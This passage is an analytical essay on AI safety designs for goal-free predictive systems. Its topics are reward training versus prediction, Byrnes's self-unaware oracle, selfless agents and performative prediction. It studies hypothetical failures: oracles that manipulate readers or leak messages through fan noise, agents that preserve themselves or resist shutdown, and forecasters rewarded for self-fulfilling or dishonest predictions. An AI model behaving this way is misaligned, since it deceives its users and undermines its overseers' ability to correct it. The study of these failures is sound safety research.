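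The Einstein example has the same weakness. Simplicity and accuracy are good tests of a finished theory, and programmers can write them into code, but they give much less guidance about which of many half-formed ideas to develop next. Einstein also cared about the problem and kept working on it for years. Every human brain that has made a discovery had drives as well as a model of the world, so the brain is evidence that the two kinds of learning can work together, but it can't show how well the model would do alone.

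### How much reasoning ability comes from reward

AI models allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training by reward. The *base model* has learned only by predicting text. Developers then often train it with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This makes the model much better at mathematics and programming. If the reward had taught it to reason, a system trained only on prediction would lack an important ability.

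Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving each model many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The usual score, with one attempt, shows how reliable a model is, while a large k shows how many problems it can solve at all.

Reward training can raise the number of problems a model solves on the first attempt while lowering the number it can solve over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 300 problems on any attempt. It would solve about 6 with one attempt each, but about 277 with 128 attempts each. If reward training raised the chance to 60% on 200 of the problems and lowered it to zero on the rest, the model would solve about 120 on the first attempt, but never more than 200 however many attempts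 it made.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, and ran similar tests on programming and on questions about images. The reward-trained models did better when given one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. One reward-trained model began nearly 30% ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind.

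A model with enough attempts might guess the right number, so the team also read the reasoning. On the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions, the base model answered 25 correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The reward-trained model also answered 25 correctly, with valid reasoning in at least one attempt for 23.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) later examined the same effect using 29 problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29. The researchers concluded that short training of this kind mainly brings out abilities the model already has, while longer training can add modest improvements in reasoning.

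These results depend on the problems. Nobody outside the developers knew exactly what the original training text covered for the models that Yue and colleagues tested. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) removed this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems. The models first learned by prediction from problems that took 2 to 10 steps. They then practised with rewards, and a solution counted only if every step and the answer were correct.

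On problems of 2 to 10 steps, the rewarded practice improved the first attempt but not the result after 128 attempts. On longer problems it did add ability, improving the result after 128 attempts by up to 42%, provided the models practised on problems of 11 to 14 steps, just beyond what they had mastered. When the researchers moved the arithmetic to an unfamiliar setting, practice worked if that setting had made up at least 1% of the earlier training, but failed if it had made up 0.1% or none.

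The strongest evidence for reward comes from tasks where a model uses tools over several rounds. Zhai (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and rounds. The reward-trained model's lead over its base model widened with more attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. Training on matched examples without reward made the model worse on the same tasks. Zhai concludes that the gain came from the model's own exploration, not from seeing more data. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes the emerging view that reward mostly sharpens existing abilities but may produce new behaviour near the limit of a model's competence.

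Training a model only to predict gives it a great deal of reasoning ability, which is encouraging for goal-free systems. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, so a high score helps a user only if somebody can recognise the right answer. The researchers had an answer key, whereas a person who asks whether a new drug will work and receives 128 conflicting answers does not. Reward training mostly improved the model's sense of which line of thought to follow, which is what Yudkowsky argues a thinker needs. Ordinary code could replace some of this by generating many attempts and checking each one, but only where checking is possible, and with many times the computation.

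What the system is rewarded for also matters. In most of these experiments, it was rewarded for correctly answering a problem whose solution was already known. Such a system learns to choose thoughts that lead to correct answers, but nothing in the reward favours one state of the world over another. Older work tended to contrast prediction with action as a whole. For example, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) presented a trade-off between modelling the world and modelling an agent. The newer experiments make it possible to ask the narrower question of whether a system can learn to choose its thoughts from a reward that depends only on accuracy.

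### LawZero's rule for tools and searches

LawZero's design for a Scientist AI depends on thinking being possible without motives. Bengio and colleagues accept in their 2026 paper that no system can consider everything, so the design uses two trained components. For each question, the Explainer proposes a few statements worth considering. The Predictor alone estimates how likely those statements are to be true, and the system averages over the possibilities.

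Suppose the question is whether a bridge will hold, and the Explainer proposes the statement "a main cable is cracked". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 20%, and gives the bridge a 50% chance of holding if the cable is cracked and a 99% chance if it isn't. The overall chance that the bridge holds is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 89%. A proposal about the colour of the paint would not have changed the estimate. The Explainer's choices are useful for an end, as Yudkowsky said they must be, but that end is a better estimate of a probability.

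Bengio and colleagues apply the same idea to tools such as databases, simulations and programs that run code. The system may use a tool only if doing so reduces the error in its answer to the current question. The result may enter the Predictor only as evidence, and using the tool must not train the Predictor to steer the world. If a trained component selects the tools, it should be judged by how much it improves the training objective, which measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the probabilities that the data support. The component could therefore learn that a database of clinical trials helps with questions about drugs, but it could not learn from whether patients recovered or readers liked the answer.

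The rule limits the purpose of the tools but allows any action that serves it. Renting 10,000 servers might reduce the error on the current question, and so might an experiment that releases a chemical into a river. Bengio and colleagues leave such decisions to the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit, auditable criteria. The protection therefore depends on a list of permitted tools, much like the list of options in the bridge example. They say that designing a full agent with tools is beyond the scope of their paper. They also warn that training the Predictor on feedback from its own interactions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. Avoiding such training could make the Predictor worse at using tools if Zhai is right that models learn to use them well through their own exploration, although a separate tool-selecting component might do the exploring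 instead.

The first part of the rule concerns the current question, but the training objective adds up errors over many questions. Like the bridge program with ten questions to answer, a component rewarded for reducing that total could learn to choose a lasting gain in computing power over a better answer to the current question. Scoring each choice of tool only on the question at hand would remove that incentive.

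## A system with no concept of itself

Another way to keep a thinking system from trying to acquire more computers is to build it without a self-model, as Byrnes proposed in 2019. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* he called a predictive system "self-unaware" if its world-model gives no special status to the system itself, any part of it or anything it causes.

A system with no concept of itself can still know about AI. Suppose it runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads a news story about a new AI project on the same supercomputer. Its world-model would include the project, the machine and perhaps the staff, but not the fact that the project is "me". Likewise, a system learning anthropology would represent kinship and ritual, but not the fact that it was learning about them.

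A street map can be complete in the same way. It may show the building it hangs in, drawn like any other, and still be of little use to a lost visitor until someone adds a dot marked "you are here". Byrnes argued that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, and compared this to Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be. A system that learns by reward needs something like the dot, because it has to learn what follows from its own actions.

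### Three example systems and one question

Byrnes gave three examples of such a system, all of which learn by prediction. One is an imaginary computer of unlimited power that, like AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. Another is a distant descendant of GPT-2, which was then OpenAI's newest language model. The last imitates the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. It would build many small models of short stretches of data, then higher-level models that predict which of the small ones will come next. Byrnes added that engineers should not copy the neocortex too literally, because a real one learns about itself by moving muscles and observing the result.

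It is awkward to get an answer from such a system, because it doesn't know that anyone is asking. Byrnes proposed using ordinary, unintelligent code to search the world-model for the most probable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer in the next ten years. The code might print a story about a university scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y and finds that together they cure all cancers. People would then combine X and Y themselves. The equivalent with a language model is to write the start of a sentence reporting that scientists found a cure in 2030 and let the model finish it.

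Suppose the model gives the story about X and Y a probability of 0.3%, a story about a gene therapy 0.1%, and a story in which a plague kills everyone, and so ends cancer, 0.0001%. The code prints the story about X and Y. The ranking depends only on how likely each story is to happen, not on what will happen once somebody reads the answer, so an answer doesn't rank higher for influencing its reader.

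A search for the most probable story will favour vague ones, because adding a detail can never make a story more probable. "Scientists discover a cure" beats any story that explains what the cure is, so the programmers would have to specify in the query which details every scenario must include. Byrnes worried that a scenario might describe a successful treatment but leave out, as an irrelevant detail, that it later kills the patients. He suggested checking that the scenario's probability was not absurdly small and asking follow-up questions, such as what the therapy would do to lifespan and how it works in the cell. The answers might be wrong, but he did not expect them to be manipulative.

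Byrnes listed another weakness of the language-model version among the open questions in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. A system trained to predict text naturally predicts what a fallible person would write about a cure, whether or not the cure works. He hoped that labelling some of the training text as highly reliable would help, because the system might learn to associate the label with truth, and users could then add the label to their questions.

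### Why manipulation should drop out

Byrnes argued that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to choose an output for its effect on a reader. It must represent its own activity, such as having just written a 1 to memory, and the consequences of that activity, such as the programmers seeing the 1 and changing their behaviour. If either is missing, the system cannot plan to deceive anyone or to protect the computer it runs on.

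Designers could therefore try to remove either kind of knowledge. A commenter on the post favoured removing the knowledge of consequences, by keeping every trace of the system's influence on the world out of its data, but he was not hopeful that this would work. He had worked for a company that sold advertising data and removed personal details from its records to meet the legal standard for exporting them from the EU. The company later found that it could still narrow an anonymised record down to about three people. Removing every effect of a famous AI from the internet would be far harder than hiding one customer in a database.

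Byrnes agreed and chose to remove the self-knowledge. The system could then read anything about AI's effects on the world, because it would have no representation of its own activity to connect them to. He saw this as a design problem like those in computer security. Programmers might label some variables as describing the world and others as describing the system's own processing, and an automatic check could prove that no information passes from one group to the other. He acknowledged that information might still leak through a flaw such as a race condition, a bug in which a program's result depends on the accidental timing of its parts.

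A check of this kind suits a program whose variables people have named. In a neural network, knowledge is spread across a vast number of unlabeled learned settings, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. The check could keep the computer's own logs out of the training data, but it could not detect whether the network had worked out from a newspaper which machine it was running on. Much therefore depends on Byrnes's claim that third-person facts never add up to a "me".

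### Reading about itself in the news

The claim that such a system has no concept of itself is hardest to defend after the system's first success. Suppose it can still read the internet, and the newspapers are full of stories about the oracle in Mexico that cured cancer. A good predictor will now include the oracle in its model of the world and try to predict the oracle's behaviour, perhaps even by reading its source code. It cannot do this perfectly, because a complete simulation of itself would have to contain a simulation of that simulation, and so on without end. It would use an approximate model instead, as it does for everything else.

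If the operators then ask for the least improbable scenario in which someone cures Alzheimer's disease, the answer may begin with scientists in Mexico consulting their oracle. If the world-model depicts that oracle as manipulative, the most probable story would contain a manipulative answer, and the real system would print it without any motive to manipulate. Byrnes considered this extremely unlikely, because such a belief would be a very specific error that "came out of nowhere". But the internet contains many stories about deceitful machines, and a system trained to predict the internet might take its expectations about oracles from them.

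His precaution was to ask for a scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure. This keeps the oracle's picture of itself, accurate or not, out of the answer. But it also limits the system to discoveries that people might plausibly make without such help. The further a question lies beyond current science, the less probable those discoveries become, and the more the answer depends on parts of the world-model that have been tested against little evidence.

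Byrnes thought the system could help improve its own design even without self-knowledge. People could describe it in the third person, as if "holding up a giant mirror", and ask how scientists might make this type of system better. People would then make the changes themselves.

### Whether a self-model would form anyway

One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but said nobody knew how to build one. He pointed out that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. He expected all three of Byrnes's examples to develop self-models, though he had some doubt about Solomonoff induction for technical reasons. He said the brain-like system resembled a description of humans, who are self-aware.

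A self-model might help the oracle predict text about itself. Suppose its training continues after it becomes famous, and one hidden passage is a newspaper's report of the answer it gave the previous day. A predictor that doesn't connect itself with "the oracle in Mexico" has to guess what the oracle would have said, while one that does can work out its own answer to the question and use that. The second predictor makes smaller errors, so training favours it, even though nobody asked for a self-model.

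The advantage largely disappears if the developers collect all the training data before the system produces any answers. Lukas Finnveden conceded a similar point in a later discussion of a different predictor, saying that a system trained only on data it cannot affect and then frozen would probably not learn to exploit its influence on events. This protection is weaker for today's language models, because developers train new ones on internet text that already includes writing by and about their predecessors. Recognising the style of a closely related model could be useful for the same reason as self-recognition.

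Byrnes withdrew two of his arguments in response to comments. He had suggested that any system that takes an input, performs a fixed calculation and prints the result must be self-unaware, because a correct calculation gives the same answer wherever it runs. A commenter replied that an ordinary reward-trained agent can also be a fixed calculation. Byrnes first defended the argument by distinguishing systems that receive new inputs from their environment while running, but later marked it as wrong by his own definition. He had also claimed that a computer with unlimited computing power would obviously not arrive at the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He later corrected this, noting that the computer only selects a predictive program, and that it is not obvious whether that program would be self-unaware.

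The remaining aim was to build a world-model that lacks one kind of belief, roughly "I am a predictive model, and I am probably running on some hardware somewhere". A system with that belief could search the news for the hardware. Byrnes described a design, which he admitted was unrealistic, to show that a model without the belief was at least conceivable. Programmers list an enormous number of possible world-models, none of which has a component that stands for "me" or "my actions". A simple controller runs them all forward, compares each one's prediction with the next piece of data, and raises the probability of those that did well. If two models start out equally likely, and one gave the next bit an 80% chance while the other gave it 20%, their probabilities become 80% and 20%. After 100,000 years of online video, the controller outputs the best model.

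The design requires people to write the structure of every candidate by hand, which nobody does for a neural network. Even in a hypothetical system built this way, leaving out a component labelled "me" would not guarantee that the system had no concept of itself, because an unlabelled component could play the same role if its value always matched what the system was about to print.

Another commenter objected that the separation between a system and the world exists only in people's models of it. He mentioned the "anvil problem", in which a machine that does not represent itself as a physical object has no reason to avoid dropping an anvil on its own head. He worried that even a computer with no network connection, kept inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves, might get a message out. Someone might carry a phone past security, and the system might learn to vary the speed of its cooling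 fan so that the phone's microphone picked up the message. The example shows that a computer can affect its surroundings whether or not it represents itself. It is less persuasive about what a self-unaware oracle would do, because the system could not send the message deliberately without knowing about the fan, the phone and its own connection to both, and sending it by accident would take the kind of luck that Byrnes thought astronomically rare.

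### A predictor that meets itself as one more object

John Maxwell went further than Byrnes and argued that engineers should expect a system to lack self-knowledge by default. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), he responded to a story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about a fictional prediction machine, and offered the prize for explaining what could go wrong with his own version of it. Maxwell's machine might find in its data a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that seems to make accurate predictions, and model it like anything else. He suspected that the machine would need extra code to treat that thing as special. The word "dualist" recalls the philosophical view that mind and body are separate, since the machine doing the thinking and the machine described in its data remain separate in its world-model.

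Maxwell supported this by pointing out that people have brains but are not born knowing how brains work. They have to find out by observation, as they do with the liver or the moon. In the same way, training does not automatically give a model knowledge of its own code.

A user called evhub replied that training tends to favour simple models, and that having an "ego" is simpler. Suppose that a system's prediction machinery takes 1,000 units of information to describe. If the data forces the system to model itself, a dualist needs a second description of that machinery inside its world-model, or about 2,000 units in total. A system that reuses its existing machinery needs only 10 more units to connect it to the object called Predict-O-Matic, or 1,010 in total. Pressure towards simplicity would therefore produce the connection.

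Maxwell answered that a file compression program does not become unusually good at compressing its own source code merely because it "already knows about itself". But evhub's argument was about the length of the model, not of the data. Modern networks have no separate, hand-written part for making predictions, so training already stores the knowledge of how to predict, and storing it twice would make the model needlessly long.

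On this point evhub seems right, but sharing machinery does not amount to having an ego. A chess player may predict an opponent's move by asking what she would do in the same position, without confusing herself with the opponent. Maxwell made a similar point with staplers. Someone may assume that a new stapler works like the others he has seen without believing that all staplers are the same object. A predictor could likewise use its own machinery to forecast the Predict-O-Matic and still treat it as a separate thing.

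The sharing does differ from a chess player's in that whatever changes the predictor's answer also changes its forecast of the Predict-O-Matic's answer, and always in the same way. Training can build on this reliable pattern if the system's answers keep coming back to it as data. Byrnes, who joined the discussion, also doubted that dualism would be the default, though he thought a system that provably stayed self-unaware as it grew more capable would be a giant leap for AI safety.

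evhub also objected that a predictor may not be safe even if it stands in the same relation to itself as a neuroscientist does to her own brain, because neuroscientists have goals and pursue them with great skill. An agent can be ignorant of its own mechanism. Although a neuroscientist does not fully understand her brain, she has a very good idea of which body is hers and what she can do with it.

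### Removing the self from an agent

Byrnes wanted an oracle without self-knowledge, but warned in a footnote that an agent built this way would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model. In 2023, *Building selfless agents to avoid instrumental self-preservation* proposed a way to build one anyway. It argued that a system cannot pursue its own survival if it cannot consider its own mortality. A person who believes their mind will outlive their body and go to heaven is more willing to die for a cause. An insect with no idea of itself cannot plan to survive, although instinct may keep it alive.

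The proposed agent uses a language model to think. Each time the model produces a thought, a second call to the same model checks whether the thought refers to the system itself. If it does, the program discards the thought and tries again until one passes. This check does not catch instinctive self-preservation. For example, the thought "prevent internet outages" does not mention the system but may help preserve it. The program therefore requires a separate call, which does not share all the context, to explain every action. The explanations go into a memory that the agent can add to but not erase. If a check of the memory ever finds a self-reference, the program shuts the agent down.

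The author expected the risk to shrink over time, because each further self-referring action leaves another entry that the check could catch. If each check caught 90% of self-references and the checks were independent, the chance of missing ten in a row would be one in ten billion. But the checks would not be independent, because the same model does them all. If it misses a turn of phrase once, it may miss it every time. The author saw using a single model as a strength, reasoning that a model could not hide a message from itself.

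The post left experiments to future work. The author also admitted that an enemy could destroy the agent by making it think about itself, that the design would not suit a car or a household appliance, and that the agent might build a second agent without the restriction. A commenter who liked the proposal worried about the extra calls and about preventing the agent from thinking about its own thinking, which is often useful.

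The more basic problem is that an agent with a goal can protect itself without any concept of itself. Suppose an agent with no such concept is given the task of curing a disease. It learns that a program in a certain building is close to finding the cure and that the building's owner is about to go bankrupt. The program is the agent itself, but the agent doesn't need to know that to conclude that the research must continue and the building must stay open. The author acknowledged that the design does not prevent an agent from seeking power for the sake of its task, but he did not expect it to work out that its survival depended on the company that owned the hardware. To protect itself, though, the agent would only need to know that the research depended on the company.

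*No-self as an alignment target*, a short post, borrows the Buddhist idea that there is no permanent self. It proposes training language models to behave as if they accepted that they stop existing at the end of each output, so that they would not resist being shut down. One commenter replied, much as Bostrom had argued, that having aims is reason enough to resist a permanent shutdown. Another thought the training might backfire, since teaching a system to deny that it has a self gives it more occasions to think about having one.

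### From self-knowledge to the use of self-knowledge

A system that is not an agent may be harmless even if it has a concept of itself, just as an agent may be dangerous without one. A commenter on Byrnes's original post argued that an agent needs a set of available actions, a rule for choosing among them, and a world-model in which its own action is a variable. Writing "I am running on this specific computer" into a system's memory would supply none of these, and deleting the sentence from an agent's memory would not stop it from being an agent. Byrnes found this very reasonable, but he was still unsure what would happen when a system included itself in its models.

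In the follow-up post a few weeks later, he dropped the requirement, calling the attempt to cut off all self-knowledge "entirely unnecessary". He noted that it might also make the world-model worse, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. For example, a doctor can discard a fact she learned from a discredited study only if she remembers where she learned it.

Byrnes listed restrictions on how people train and use the system, in place of self-unawareness. It would only answer questions about imagined worlds without advanced AI. Its developers would fix the training data and their order in advance, and would stop all learning once training ended. It could not ask follow-up questions or run other software. Any code for asking it questions would be a wrapper around its existing ability to fill in hidden data. Byrnes suspected that some of these rules were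 stricter than necessary and that the list might be missing others.

By 2021 he thought "self-awareness" had been the wrong term from the start. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* made his contrast between Algorithm Land and the real world more precise. It defined consequences inside a program as those that would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Processing is "4th-wall-breaking", like an actor addressing the audience, if any step becomes more likely because of anticipated consequences outside the program, and "within-universe" otherwise. The anticipation can be implicit, as when a robot repeats a movement because it once brought a reward.

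Byrnes illustrated the difference with a predictor that learns partly by predicting its own internal activity from one moment to the next. It might predict simple patterns correctly and still be surprised by the rest, much as it would be with the weather. It would break the fourth wall only if it began to adjust its current activity to make the next moment easier to predict. The predictor has the same information about itself in both cases, but it uses that information to steer its activity only in the second.

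This is a better target than the original one because it concerns the behaviour people are worried about, but it is harder to inspect. A programmer can look for a variable that describes the system. To find out whether a step happens because of its outside effects, the programmer would have to trace causes that, in a large network, may be spread over billions of operations. Byrnes did not claim that the barrier was absolute. If the universe were a computer simulation, nearly everything people do would be processing within it, yet a few people who took the idea seriously might try to influence whoever was running it. He thought a predictor would have to make a bigger leap than a human, who already chooses actions for their effects, and that nothing in its training would push it to do so. He said this argument still needed to be made rigorous.

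By then he had also lost some interest in the question. He had come to think that learning by prediction alone would probably not produce human-level general AI, and he wanted to use the argument for one component of a larger system that would also plan and learn from reward. He wrote that proving this component safe would be an infinitesimal step towards showing that the whole system was safe. A prediction could also change events through the people who read it, even if the system that made it had no concept of itself.

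### What current models know about themselves

Today's chatbots readily describe themselves as AI systems and name the company that made them. This is weak evidence of a self-model in Byrnes's sense, because developers train them to reply this way, and a model could learn the reply as it learns any other fact. An actor playing Hamlet can say he is the Prince of Denmark without believing it, though the actor has a concept of himself and a chatbot may not.

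A more telling case would be a model that accurately reported something about itself that it had not learned from any text. The AI researcher Owain Evans discussed this possibility on the podcast AXRP (2025). Training might give a model the goal of pleasing its users, even at the expense of the truth, although nothing in the training data specified that goal. Evans suggested that the model might be able to report the goal, because it would influence the model's behaviour and the model might have some self-awareness.

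A model's accurate report of its own goal would count against the idea that models know themselves only from what others have written about them. It would not show that the model knew which computer it was running on, or that it chose its answers for their effects. A failure to report the goal would be even harder to interpret, because the model might have no access to it or might be trying to please a user who hoped to hear that it had no such goal.

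Knowing one's tendencies is also different from knowing how one works. Maxwell proposed hiding some of a network's settings and asking it to predict them from the others. He expected it to do terribly because nobody had trained it for the task. That seems likely, but evhub replied that it was the wrong test, since a model may understand its own predictions without understanding the settings that produce them. Similarly, people can often say what they would order in a restaurant, but not which neurons would be involved.

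The self that a chatbot presents is also usually short-lived. *No-self as an alignment target* notes that companies mostly deploy language models without lasting memory, so each conversation starts afresh. It proposes testing complete systems that do keep a memory. The tests would measure how promptly a system stops when told to, after a prompt designed to bring out a sense of self, and whether its character stays the same across different versions of a conversation.

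If the system stopped promptly, that would be a useful result, but it might still have no notion of what stopping meant. A closer test for an oracle would be to ask it the same factual question twice, once adding that the answer will decide whether the developers delete the model. If the answer shifted in the model's favour, the model would be either connecting its output to its own future or imitating the many fictional characters who bargain for their lives. If the answer stayed the same, the model might not make that connection, or it might not believe the threat.

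## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can change the event it describes. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another route, and the road stays clear. Investors who hear that a share will rise buy it, and the price goes up. A *self-fulfilling prediction* comes true because somebody released it, while a *self-defeating* one turns out false for the same reason.

The problem is older than AI. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern, before he helped found game theory, thought any economic forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described, and concluded that this made economic forecasts invalid. Three later scholars disagreed, arguing that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes, provided the outcome varies continuously with the prediction.

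The training reward also matters for an AI system. An indifferent predictor must not learn from the effects of its own answers. Even training that rewards only accuracy violates this condition if the answers influence the events that determine the score.

### How an accuracy score can favour a bank run

A common score for probability forecasts is the *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave 90% to the actual outcome loses 0.105 nats (the unit of this measure), and one who gave it 1% loses 4.605. Developers use the same measure to train language models to predict text. As long as forecasts can't influence events, forecasters minimise their expected loss by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

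Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that announcing a 10% chance keeps most of them calm, so that the chance of a run really is 10%, while announcing 99% starts a panic that makes the chance 99%. The expected losses are:

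Announcing 10%: 0.1 × 2.303 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 0.325 nats

Announcing 99%: 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056 nats

Both forecasts are accurate, but 99% scores better because a nearly certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. A training procedure that tries both announcements and reinforces whichever scores better will teach the system to announce 99%, and the bank will probably fail, although nobody asked for a run and the scoring rule includes nothing about banks. Developers who looked only at the forecasting record would conclude that the system forecasts very well.

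### Fixed points and best scores

A *fixed point* is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. If f(p) is the chance of a run once the newspaper has announced p, a fixed point is any p for which f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues gave their bank a specific reaction curve:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

This curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Other announcements produce a chance that differs from the one announced.

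| Announced chance | Resulting chance | Expected log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 30% | 25% | 0.565 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.252 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same loss, because the log loss treats a probable run and a probable non-run alike. The lowest loss on this curve comes from announcing about 97%, although the real chance of a run is then only about 94%. The exaggeration makes the forecast a little less accurate, but it also makes the run more certain, which reduces the loss by more. A system that minimised its loss here would therefore be slightly dishonest and would help cause a run.

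Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper score, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how events react to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, though the situations were artificially simple.

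A better score can solve only part of the problem. For events with two outcomes, some scores push the best report as close to the truth as designers like. These scores need enormously higher stakes for some probabilities than for others, so a system trained on them might predict poorly where the stakes were low. When there are several fixed points, these scores still favour the highest or the lowest, which in the bank example means a calm day or a panic. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scores can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructs a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model where the user can audit predictions.

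The general theory comes from Perdomo and colleagues, who set it out in 2020 in a paper called *Performative Prediction*. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, Z for a piece of data, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on that data. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. In their setting the source is D(θ), which depends on the model that people are using. This gives two different things that a trainer might look for:

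Performatively optimal: the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ)

Performatively stable: a θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ*)

In the optimal case, changing θ changes both the forecasts and the world, so a model can improve its score by changing the world. In the stable case, the world stays as θ* made it, and no other model would predict that world better. On the bank's curve, 97% is optimal, while 10%, 60% and 90% are stable. Many researchers in this field want models that do well on the data those models bring about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that their algorithms may try to anticipate the shift that a model causes. This helps a company whose predictions keep going out of date, but it is close to the behaviour that designers of a goal-free AI want to exclude.

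### Blocking the learning signal

Designers can avoid the reward for steering by changing how training uses the score. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson studied training that treats the chance of the event as fixed when adjusting a forecast. If the system announced 30% and the chance turned out to be 25%, training moves the forecast towards 25%, without accounting for how a different announcement would have changed that chance. Ordinary step-by-step training on observed outcomes already works this way. A procedure that samples announcements and reinforces the ones with good scores still rewards steering, because those scores include the effect of each announcement on the event.

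With the signal blocked, a forecast can settle only at a fixed point, where the announced chance matches the actual one. On the bank's curve, a newspaper that starts at 30% and always announces the chance it last observed will announce about 25%, then 20%, then 15%, and approach 10%. One that starts at 70% will announce 72%, then 74%, and approach 90%. Each newspaper's first guess determines whether the bank is likely to survive, even though neither newspaper aims at any result. Treutlein and Hudson accept this drawback. They prefer an oracle that reaches a fixed point by accident to one that optimises which fixed point it reaches, though they think it safest to ask only about things that the oracle can't influence.

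### Forecasts that can't come true

Sometimes there is no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast puts the chance of many infections above 50%, the government orders social distancing and there are few infections. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the government does nothing and there are many, so every possible forecast is wrong. This doesn't contradict the three scholars who answered Morgenstern, because the outcome here jumps when the forecast crosses 50%.

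Boeken and colleagues propose making the forecast conditional on the response. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it is correct whatever the government decides. Climate scientists do the same when they predict global temperatures for several scenarios of future pollution. The conditions have to cover every way the forecast affects the outcome. If a frightening forecast also makes people stay at home without an order, a forecast conditional only on the order could be wrong.

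Conditional forecasts can still reward dishonesty. Suppose an old drug cures 5% of patients, a new one cures 60%, and doctors use whichever drug the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, doctors use the new drug and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.673 nats, because individual results are hard to predict. If the forecaster falsely says the new drug cures 1%, doctors use the old one, the expected loss falls to 0.199, and the lie goes undetected because nobody takes the new drug. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in general even for conditional forecasts. Their remedies are to tie the forecaster's score to how well the decision turns out for the person making it, or to score an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities.

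Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that a forecaster can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence them. He uses a different standard of accuracy, based on whether particular tests can distinguish the predictions from what happened. In the Covid example, a forecaster could alternate between 49% and 51%. Infections would be high after every 49% and low after every 51%, so they would be high about half the time, as forecast. The forecasts would pass a test that treated 49% and 51% as the same, but they would be useless to the government. Perdomo also shows that predictions accurate in this sense are often undesirable.

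### Self-fulfilling predictions without self-awareness

A system with no self-model can't plan to make its own forecasts come true, which suggests that self-unawareness would remove the problem. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), the Abram Demski story that prompted John Maxwell's posts, explores related worries through a fictional prediction machine. An engineer in the story remarks that the machine's answer isn't really separate from the observation it expects, so asking how likely the observation is given the answer would amount to asking how likely an event is given that it happens.

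Demski argued in a later discussion that a machine might settle into self-fulfilling answers even if it never searched for them. He imagined someone who often asks the machine what they will do next and tends to follow the answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new regularity, and the predictions that work best as suggestions last longest. The machine and its user together optimise for such predictions, though neither has to intend it.

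Maxwell had doubted that self-fulfilling predictions would arise by default, but then described another way they could arise, which needs no self-awareness. Suppose that machine A knows nothing about itself but has learned that machine B's forecasts nearly always come true. A makes predictions by composing a story about the future and revising it until it is as plausible as possible. In the story, an important person is about to ask B a question and act on the answer. A false forecast from B would make the story less plausible, so A changes the forecast to match what happens next. But a different forecast makes the person act differently, so A must also revise the later events. A stops revising at a fixed point, where B's forecast and its consequences agree. If B is in fact A, then A has made a self-fulfilling prediction while believing that it was predicting a different machine.

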